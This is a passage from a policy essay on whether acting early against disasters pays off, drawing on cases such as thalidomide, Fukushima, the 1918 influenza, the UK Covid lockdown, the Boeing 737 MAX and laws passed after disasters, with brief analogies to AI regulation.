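Governments could make up for short memories by preparing for disasters, but voters may give them little credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) used US data on disaster spending, damage and presidential election results by county. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

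Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. They conclude that governments spend too little on preparedness because presidents gain votes by spending on relief but not by spending on preparedness.

The figure of 15 is an average for the projects the government funded. Officials probably start with the most useful projects, so doubling the budget would bring a lower return on the added money. Counties that receive grants may also differ from others in ways that affect later damage. Even if the true return were a third as large, preparedness would still save much more than it costs. No comparable estimate exists for AI, because there is no long record of damage like the one used for storms and floods.

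Voters can reasonably behave this way, because they see relief payments but can't easily tell whether a flood barrier was worth its cost until there is a flood. Publishing independent inspections of such work might therefore change the incentive more than telling voters to think ahead.

### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

The studies agree more about effort than about results. Drug companies and households both do more after a failure and less as time passes, and the launch estimates also suggest that lessons fade, though slowly. Research on airlines, railways, mines and launches reports learning from failure, but the transplant study finds almost none and casts doubt on the method used in much of the other research.

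Even if frequent accidents do make organisations safer, rare disasters may not. Haunschild and Sullivan report that the nine largest US airlines averaged 18 serious incidents and about three accidents a year between 1986 and 1996. If an organisation that typically has 18 incidents a year has 9 in the year after a reform, it has good evidence of progress, because chance alone would produce a number that low less than 2 per cent of the time. But if a reform halves the risk of a disaster that happens once in 50 years on average, the chance of going 20 years without one rises from 67 per cent to 82 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would be likely either way, and would be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

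Small accidents help in that situation only if they share causes with the large one, as the loss of foam from Atlantis did. Otherwise, a falling accident rate may add to the false assurance that Vaughan described.

Learning from failures also requires the technology to stay similar long enough for the lessons to apply. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of later flights. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next.

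All these statistics also come from industries that survived their accidents and could usually investigate the causes. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might prevent both survival and investigation.

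## Historical cases where one party acted early and another late

Disasters that happen once in a generation are too rare for statistics to be of much use. Occasionally, two parties face much the same danger and one acts sooner, or a single party has two chances to take the same step. These cases come closest to isolating the effect of timing, but none does so fully, because the early and late parties also differed in other ways.

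### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide, a sedative, in 1954 and began selling it without prescription in 1957. Companies in Britain and many other countries sold it too, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the American company Richardson-Merrell obtained a licence and applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell the drug in the United States.

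The application went to Frances Kelsey, who was in her first month at the agency, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Frances Kathleen Oldham Kelsey, MD*. Nobody at the FDA knew then that thalidomide could harm unborn children. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that Kelsey refused approval because the company's studies were incomplete and did not support its claims. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months, and began asking for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell kept sending data that her team found inadequate. Its representatives visited the office about 50 times over 18 months, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Frances Kathleen Oldham Kelsey*.

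On 29 November 1961, Grünenthal told Richardson-Merrell that it was taking thalidomide off the German market. By then the drug had caused many severe birth defects. WETA reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, and the National Library of Medicine puts the combined total for Germany and Britain in the thousands.

Both countries ended up keeping thalidomide off the market, so the main difference was timing. The German withdrawal stopped new exposure, but it came after four years of sales and could not help children whose mothers had already taken the drug.

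The number of American children the refusal protected is less certain. The United States had more than four times as many births a year as West Germany, so the German rate would have meant about 11,000 cases. The Independent quotes a campaigner for people harmed by thalidomide who thinks there could have been well over 16,000. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the delay, because if the FDA had approved the drug in late 1960, Americans would have used it for about one year before the German withdrawal, while Germans had used it for four. A quarter of 11,000 is still about 2,750, and the true figure could have been higher if American doctors had adopted the drug quickly.

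The refusal to approve thalidomide meant that Richardson-Merrell lost sales and American patients went without the sedative. Thalidomide had one real advantage over barbiturates, which was that an overdose rarely killed, while barbiturate overdoses often did. But patients had other sedatives, and a delay of about a year would have been tolerable even if the drug had proved safe.

The two countries also had different laws. An American company already had to satisfy the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, and West Germany had no comparable requirement. Kelsey could therefore stop the drug by finding the evidence of safety insufficient, while a German official would have needed evidence of harm. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to carry the same burden of proof as American drug companies.

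American restraint was also incomplete. Discover traces the 17 cases to samples of the unapproved drug that doctors had handed out and to pills that mothers had obtained abroad. Richardson-Merrell's representative telephoned the FDA the day after learning of the German withdrawal, but Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* points out that the American public heard about the danger only in the summer of 1962. The outcry that followed helped get a stricter drug law through Congress that year.

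### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami about 13 metres high that hit two nuclear plants, Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi. Both plants' owners had expected a wave of about 3 metres when they planned their first reactors.

Tohoku Electric built the Onagawa nuclear plant on ground 14.8 metres above the local reference level. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, a paper by two of the company's engineers (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), explains that the company set up a committee of nine experts in 1968. The experts warned that an earthquake further south, like those behind the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher wave than the better-recorded tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. They could not say how much higher, but agreed that a ground level of about 15 metres would be enough. The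 company already preferred that level after comparing several options, so fear of tsunamis may not have been its only reason for choosing it.

At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) cut a natural bluff from 35 metres down to 10 metres in 1967 to make it easier to move equipment and to save on construction, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). Those savings give some idea of what a higher site costs.

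The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) gives figures for four of the plants on that coast:

| Plant | Distance from epicentre | Main ground level | Tsunami height | Outside power lines still working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 80 km | 14.8 m | 13 m | 1 of 5 | Safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 150 km | 10 m (reactors 1–4), 13 m (5–6) | 13 m | None | Three meltdowns |
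| Fukushima Daini | 160 km | 12 m | 9 m | 1 of 4 | Flooding, then safe shutdown after repairs |
| Tokai Daini | 260 km | 8 m | 5.4 m | None | Safe shutdown on backup generators |

TEPCO took some precautions against tsunamis after 1967. In 2002 it raised its estimate for Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and lifted some of the plant's seawater pumps. That July, a government research body concluded that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the offshore fault zone. TEPCO did not calculate what that would mean for its own plants until 2008, when it estimated a wave of up to 10.2 metres that would run up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the Fukushima Daiichi site. In 2011 the water reached 15.5 metres there.

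TEPCO took no protective action in response to the 2008 result. Its staff later told the National Research Council that there was no record of such earthquakes off Fukushima, that neither the engineers' society nor government agencies expected one there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. In 2009 the company and other operators asked the engineers' society to review its method, with a new version due in 2013. A commission of the Japanese parliament accused TEPCO of delaying tactics, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

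The Council's committee found the lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO was acting on other dangers at the time. After an earthquake disrupted another of its plants in July 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. TEPCO spent money after an actual earthquake but responded to a calculation by asking for more studies, which is the pattern to expect of late escalation.

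Acting on the 2008 estimate might have meant rebuilding the harbour front, but there were cheaper options, including sealing the entrances to buildings, moving generators and batteries higher, and keeping spare equipment uphill. The committee thought these might not have stopped the flooding but could have reduced the damage and given staff more time to respond. Events at neighbouring reactors support this. Reactors 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi avoided meltdowns because one air-cooled generator stayed dry. At Fukushima Daini, where one power line still worked, staff replaced damaged pumps and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable in about a day and a half.

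The accident forced everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. In December 2016 Japan's economy ministry put the cost of compensation, decontamination and decommissioning at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion at the time. Raising a few generators would have been worth the money even if it had only a small chance of preventing the accident. If the work had cost $200 million, a 1 in 950 chance would have been enough for it to pay for itself on average.

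The contrast was less sharp than it looks in hindsight. The 2008 estimate assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which releases about a sixteenth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake, so it was partly luck that the estimate came close to the actual water level. TEPCO's coast also had fewer recorded tsunamis than Onagawa's, so TEPCO's engineers had less reason to worry.

Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the coast there by about a metre, which left the main ground less than a metre above the wave. Water still got into the plant, where it disabled one of the two lines of a cooling system at the second reactor and threatened the other, according to an inspection team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2012). If the wave had been two metres higher, historians might now cite Onagawa's experts as an example of false confidence. The operator has since planned for a tsunami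 of 23.1 metres and built a seawall that reaches 29 metres, so even the company that acted early did much more after the disaster.

### American cities in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 offers a larger sample, since dozens of American cities closed schools, churches and theatres at different points in their outbreaks. Two studies published in 2007 compared the cities.

Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch studied 17 cities in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, held a large parade on 28 September and closed its schools and meeting places on 3 October. St Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and brought in similar measures two days later. Philadelphia took about two weeks longer to act after its first cases. By the end of December, excess deaths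 from influenza and pneumonia had reached 719 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and 347 per 100,000 in St Louis.

The paper estimated that the extra two weeks allowed the epidemic to double three to five times. By the simple delay formula for growing harm, Philadelphia's outbreak would have been 8 to 32 times as large as St Louis's. Its death rate was only about twice as high, because epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect and because St Louis lifted its measures in November and had a second wave. None of the cities had a second wave while its main restrictions were in force.

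Among the 17 cities, those that took several measures early had peak death rates about 50 per cent lower than the others. Their total deaths were only about 20 per cent lower, and chance could more easily explain that difference. Early action seems to have spread deaths out more than it prevented them, which still mattered because hospitals could not treat everyone at once.

Howard Markel and colleagues studied 43 cities in *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic*. Cities that acted earlier reached their peak later and had fewer total deaths, and so did cities that kept their measures for longer. The correlation between a city's response speed and its total death rate was 0.37, so speed accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in how cities ranked by death rate. The most common combination of measures, closing schools and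 banning gatherings, lasted four weeks in a typical city.

The timing of a city's response depended partly on its location. Influenza reached the east coast first, so officials further west could watch Boston and Philadelphia before their own outbreaks began. Cities further west may also have had other advantages, such as more time to prepare hospitals or a weaker strain of the virus. In 2020, the economist Robert Barro reanalysed data from the period and found that the measures had flattened the peak but had no clear effect on total deaths, probably because cities dropped them so soon. How long a city kept its restrictions may have mattered as much for total deaths as how early it began them.

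### The British lockdown of March 2020

In response to Covid-19, the British government asked people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March 2020 and made staying at home compulsory on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says modelling shows that this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The article *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, from the doctors' union BMA, gives the reduction as 48 per cent of deaths in the first wave.

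The estimate comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. A 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, also from Imperial, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, gives the same difference. They fitted a model of how the virus spread to English data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. In the second run, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown might have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

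Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (GB News, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They have a point about the presentation, since a single figure hides that range. A more specific objection is that models of this kind attribute most of the fall in infections at the end of March to the lockdown, although people had already begun to stay at home. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that fatal infections were probably falling before 23 March. If he is right, the compulsory lockdown had less effect than the model assumes, and imposing it earlier would have saved fewer lives.

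That objection is a stronger argument against the compulsory lockdown than against acting early. If voluntary distancing was enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, the government could have asked for it sooner, with less disruption. The inquiry similarly concludes that if the advisory restrictions had come in while there were fewer cases, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

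An early lockdown need not have been longer than a late one. Suppose infections double in the week before a late lockdown and then halve every two weeks. The late lockdown has to last two weeks longer than one begun a week earlier to bring infections down to the same level, so the early one starts a week sooner but ends three weeks sooner. The government can count on that benefit only if it can tell that the danger is real, which was hard in early March 2020. Testing was so limited that it wasn't clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought.

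The English and Scottish governments' responses in autumn 2020 can be compared without a model. England's government imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, and a second national lockdown followed on 5 November. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, and its cases grew more gradually and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Scotland is also less densely populated than England and had eased its summer restrictions more slowly, so the timing of the autumn measures can't explain the whole difference.

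Responding late to the first wave of Covid-19 did not lead UK governments to respond early to the next. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast acted too late again in autumn 2020, and that all four UK governments waited until infections were critical when the Alpha variant spread at the end of that year. They did not act in time until 2021, when they delayed reopening because of the Delta variant.

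### The Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had two chances to ground the 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Barkett and colleagues explain that Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. Its engineers later gave the software more power while letting it rely on a single sensor.

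The first response was quick but limited. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself. Neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight manual, so most pilots did not know it existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA deleted the name from its draft. The agency's head later said that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It required no training, and the warnings a pilot would see during an MCAS failure differed from those the procedure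 was written for.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. Airlines had this description for four months before the second crash, but pilots still had to recognise the fault among several alarms at once. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. A doctoral thesis from 2016 had found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a shock.

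The FAA had some reason to think it had time. Its risk analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That is about one every three years, for a fleet that would become many times larger than the one then flying. On those figures another crash within a few months was very unlikely, and Boeing was already working on new software. Maintenance had also failed, so nobody could be sure after one crash that the aircraft's design was the main cause, though the second crash removed most of that doubt.

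China grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 11 March 2019, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. US airlines could not fly passengers on the plane again until the FAA lifted the order in November 2020. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, and the company had estimated $18.6 billion in January 2020.

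Grounding the aircraft 132 days earlier would have saved 157 lives, but it would probably not have been much cheaper for Boeing, because the software and certification needed the same work. Boeing had a cheaper chance to act in June 2016, before any airline had the aircraft. A Boeing employee asked then what would happen if the sensor failed, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once. Another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight the software and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety problem. Testing the colleague's answer, or using the aircraft's second sensor as a check, would have cost very little compared with grounding the fleet for 20 months.

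The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports the inspector general's finding that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, partly because Boeing's briefings had played down the change. The regulator was therefore in no position to press the question earlier. Within three years, the action needed went from a design change to the grounding of a fleet, a rise in what Collingridge called control cost.

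### The pause on recombinant DNA

The dangers in all these cases were real, but the best-known example of early restraint in science concerned a danger that may have been tiny. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated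 risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in the late 1970s.

No known epidemic has come from this research, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the hazard was always small. If the precautions had been holding back a serious hazard, accidents should have followed once thousands of laboratories worked under looser rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident. In a direct test of the hazard, a team at the National Institutes of Health reported in 1979 that mice given live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected.

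The later years are more informative, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone in 1975 thought the hazard was equally likely to be serious or negligible. If a serious hazard had an 80 per cent chance of causing no visible harm under strict precautions, a few years without visible harm would lower the probability of a serious hazard only from 50 to 44 per cent. If a serious hazard then had a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden through decades of looser rules, those decades would lower the probability to about 7 per cent.

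The hazard was therefore probably small, at least for the experiments people went on to do. That does not make the pause a mistake, because Berg and his colleagues could not have known this in 1974, and a seven-month pause delayed research only briefly and was easy to reverse. It also gave them time to organise precautions for studying the hazard further. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the pause had been unnecessary. The guidelines in their stricter years are harder to defend than the pause, since they slowed research for longer and officials kept some rules after the evidence had begun to suggest that the hazard was small.

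Nobody went ahead at full speed while others waited, so there is no late party to compare. Conditions also favoured restraint, since only a few laboratories could do the work, they depended mostly on public money, and no company yet had a product to sell.

### Acting early without foreseeing the harm

The people who acted early in these cases mostly did not predict what would go wrong. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first rejected thalidomide. Onagawa's experts could not calculate the size of the tsunami that came. They asked for better evidence or left a wide safety margin, and these precautions protected against dangers they had not identified. This partly answers Collingridge's worry that people know too little early on to justify control. A regulator who does not know how a product might cause harm can still refuse it until the maker has tested it properly.

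General precautions of this kind work only against certain failures. Onagawa's height would not have protected the plant from a fault in its reactors, and requiring complete studies protects patients only if the studies look for the relevant harms. Thalidomide would have passed a review that accepted tests on adults who were not pregnant.

Late steps often ended the danger. Withdrawing thalidomide from sale prevented further exposure, and grounding the Boeing 737 MAX prevented further crashes. But these steps came only after serious harm. Thousands of children had been born with disabilities caused by thalidomide, and 346 people had died in the 737 MAX crashes. In Japan, the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant had been evacuated.

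### The bias in famous cases

Kelsey is famous because thalidomide caused a disaster elsewhere. If the drug had been harmless, few people outside Richardson-Merrell would remember that she held it back for 18 months. A list of well-known cases therefore leaves out most of the times when restraint protected nobody.

Suppose regulators delay 200 products by a year each, and this prevents four disasters that would each have done 1,000 units of harm. If each delay does 10 units of harm, the policy prevents 4,000 units and causes 2,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. If each delay does 30, the policy causes 6,000 units and does more harm than good. A historian who studied only the four averted disasters would call the policy a success in both cases.

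The same selection effect applies to late action. Regulators often let an aircraft type keep flying after an accident while the manufacturer prepares a fix, and if the fix arrives in time, there is no second crash to investigate. Many coastal power stations on low ground have never been hit by a large tsunami. Including such examples would make waiting look better than it does in the cases above.

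Other omissions favour the opposite conclusion. If West Germany had refused thalidomide as the United States did, few people would have heard of either refusal. Asilomar is an exception, largely because the scientists debated their restraint in public. The best-known successes of early action are therefore mostly partial ones, in which another party failed to act and the resulting harm showed what early action had prevented elsewhere.

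A regulator can learn from famous cases that timing sometimes makes an enormous difference, but not how often an early limit will turn out to have been needed. To estimate that, the regulator would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every drug application the FDA delayed in 1960 or every safety concern Boeing's engineers raised in 2016, and a record of what later happened in each case.

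## Laws passed after disasters and how long they held

Congress passed a drug safety law in 1938, only after a medicine had poisoned more than 100 people. That law let Frances Kelsey act early against the next disaster by holding back thalidomide in 1960. Other disasters may lead to equally useful laws, depending on what lawmakers pass while the public is paying attention and how much of it remains in force afterward.

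### Focusing events and policy windows

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as the problems competing for attention, the policies people offer as solutions, and politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want and the national mood. A *policy window* opens when the three come together. Campaigners who have spent years promoting a proposal can then present it as a solution to the problem getting public attention.

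A *focusing event* can open the policy window. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and gave Kingdon's loose term a stricter meaning. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm a particular place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible, and the public and officials must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

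Many disasters don't lead to new laws. One reason, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), is that an established group often controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event some groups try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

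DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over months. By the same test, an AI system's sudden attack on a company fits the definition better than a gradual loss of jobs to AI. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, quotes a privacy specialist as saying that the biggest event does not always bring new regulation.

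### Why disasters pass old proposals

Public attention usually fades within months, while drafting a law from nothing and negotiating it with everyone affected can take years. Legislators in a hurry therefore look for a text that already exists. They found one in each of these cases:

| Event | What already existed | Rule that followed | Time from event to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonings by a liquid medicine, autumn 1937 | A food and drug bill from 1933 | US drug law, June 1938 | About 8 months |
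| US news of thalidomide, July 1962 | A drug bill from 1961 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | International guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Chatsworth train crash, September 2008 | A recommendation from 1970 and a bill from 2007 | US rail safety law, October 2008 | 5 weeks |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | A framework treaty from March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |

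Having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee that it will become law, however. Gun control bills are also ready after every school shooting, but the ones that fail don't appear in a table of laws that passed.

### American drug law

In 1937 a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the liquid's flavour but not its safety, which no law required it to check. Federal officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

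A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for four years. It passed after the deaths created an opportunity to revive it. Lawmakers also responded to the deaths by adding the clause that mattered most to Kelsey, which required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

The drug law passed in 1962 was less closely tied to the disaster that preceded it. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought prices were too high. Opponents had already weakened his bill when the story of Kelsey and thalidomide reached the newspapers, and Congress then passed a strengthened version without his main proposals on patents and prices. The law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It also required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly, whereas under the 1938 law an application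 took effect after a set period unless officials objected.

The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug was effective, but that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The 1938 law had already kept it off the US market. Other parts of the amendments addressed the problem more directly by tightening control over experimental drugs, such as the thalidomide samples that American doctors had given to patients.

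The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had done more harm than good. New drug introductions had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law, using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, and he blamed the law for the gap. He also inferred from sales figures that buyers had wasted little on ineffective drugs before 1962, so the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

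Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain over the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, as it did in Britain, the American rules might explain the further halving. Their true effect could be somewhat larger, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews during the decade.

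The FDA also had experts re-examine medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962. Of about 3,400 products, it eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective for their stated uses. That makes Peltzman's low estimate of waste hard to accept, although he counted sales rather than products.

Peltzman's claim about delay has held up better. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a useful one rarely know it existed. Congress made no large-scale effort to speed up reviews until 1992, when it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Typical review times then fell from about two years to about one. The core of both laws is still in force.

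### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but the staff in Pennsylvania never received a warning.

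The government reformed its nuclear regulator, and by December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons from failures. Experienced staff from other companies carry out the inspections, and the heads of all the companies learn how each plant performed. Self-regulation is often weak, but it had a better chance here because the public blamed the whole industry for an accident at one plant, which gave every company a reason to press the worst performers to improve.

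Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000. The regulator was tightening its own rules over the same years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. But INPO has continued its inspections for more than four decades, far longer than the drug companies in the earlier study kept up their extra testing after an error.

No treaty followed Three Mile Island, but two followed Chernobyl, because its fallout crossed borders and the Soviet government at first told nobody. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion of 26 April 1986. By September, governments had adopted both treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They require countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours and to help one another in an emergency. The IAEA had published voluntary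 guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, when the Soviet Union was already a member.

Governments could agree so fast partly because the conventions required little of them. Neither sets any standard for how to build or run a reactor. A separate convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994, and it relies largely on countries reviewing one another's reports. Plant operators founded their own worldwide association in 1989, modeled on INPO.

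After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, IAEA members adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding requirement to design reactors so that accidents would not cause long-term land contamination, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration. The Swiss proposal could have required expensive changes to existing plants, whereas the duty found to be missing after Chernobyl cost little to accept.

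### Train control on American railways

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Connecticut, killing four people. The next year US safety investigators recommended that the government study whether to require automatic train control, which brakes a train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. They repeated the advice for almost four decades while railways objected to the cost.

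On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. Both chambers of Congress had already passed versions of a rail safety bill, and the president signed the final law 34 days after the crash. It gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver fails to, on their main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals.

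As that deadline approached, railways warned that they would have to stop services, and Congress gave them until 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. They finished installing the system in December 2020. Before then, trains without working automatic control crashed in Washington State in 2017, killing three people, and in South Carolina in 2018, killing two. Investigators said the system would have prevented both accidents. The law had taken five weeks to enact, but the railways needed years to get the radio frequencies, software and trained staff it required.

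The system's cost makes it less clear that the long delay was a mistake. Investigators count more than 300 deaths over about 50 years in accidents it could have prevented, or roughly six a year. The railway regulator estimated that the system would cost around 20 times the value of its safety benefits. Collisions at level crossings kill more than 200 Americans a year, so the same money might have saved more lives there. A dramatic crash persuaded Congress to adopt a measure that worked but may not have been the best use of the money.

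### The Montreal Protocol

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months later.

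When scientists discovered the ozone hole, negotiators already had a forum, a scientific theory and draft limits to argue over. The chemical company DuPont had long opposed limits, but by 1986 it accepted international ones and thought it could produce substitutes within about five years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also let governments tighten the limits as evidence came in, and by 1992 they had agreed to stop production in rich countries by 1996. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

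The ozone hole may have influenced the negotiations less than is usually assumed. Scientists had not yet established its cause in September 1987, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left it out of their discussions. Public alarm probably still helped, and firmer evidence that CFCs caused the hole led to the later cuts. As in the best option in the earlier doubling example, a modest early measure gave way to a stronger one.

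### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison made with AI in mind asked when warning shots lead to international agreements. It examined Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and concluded that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- an international body with technical expertise and the trust of the countries involved already exists
- the cause of the harm is clear
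- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests point the same way
- a workable solution is available

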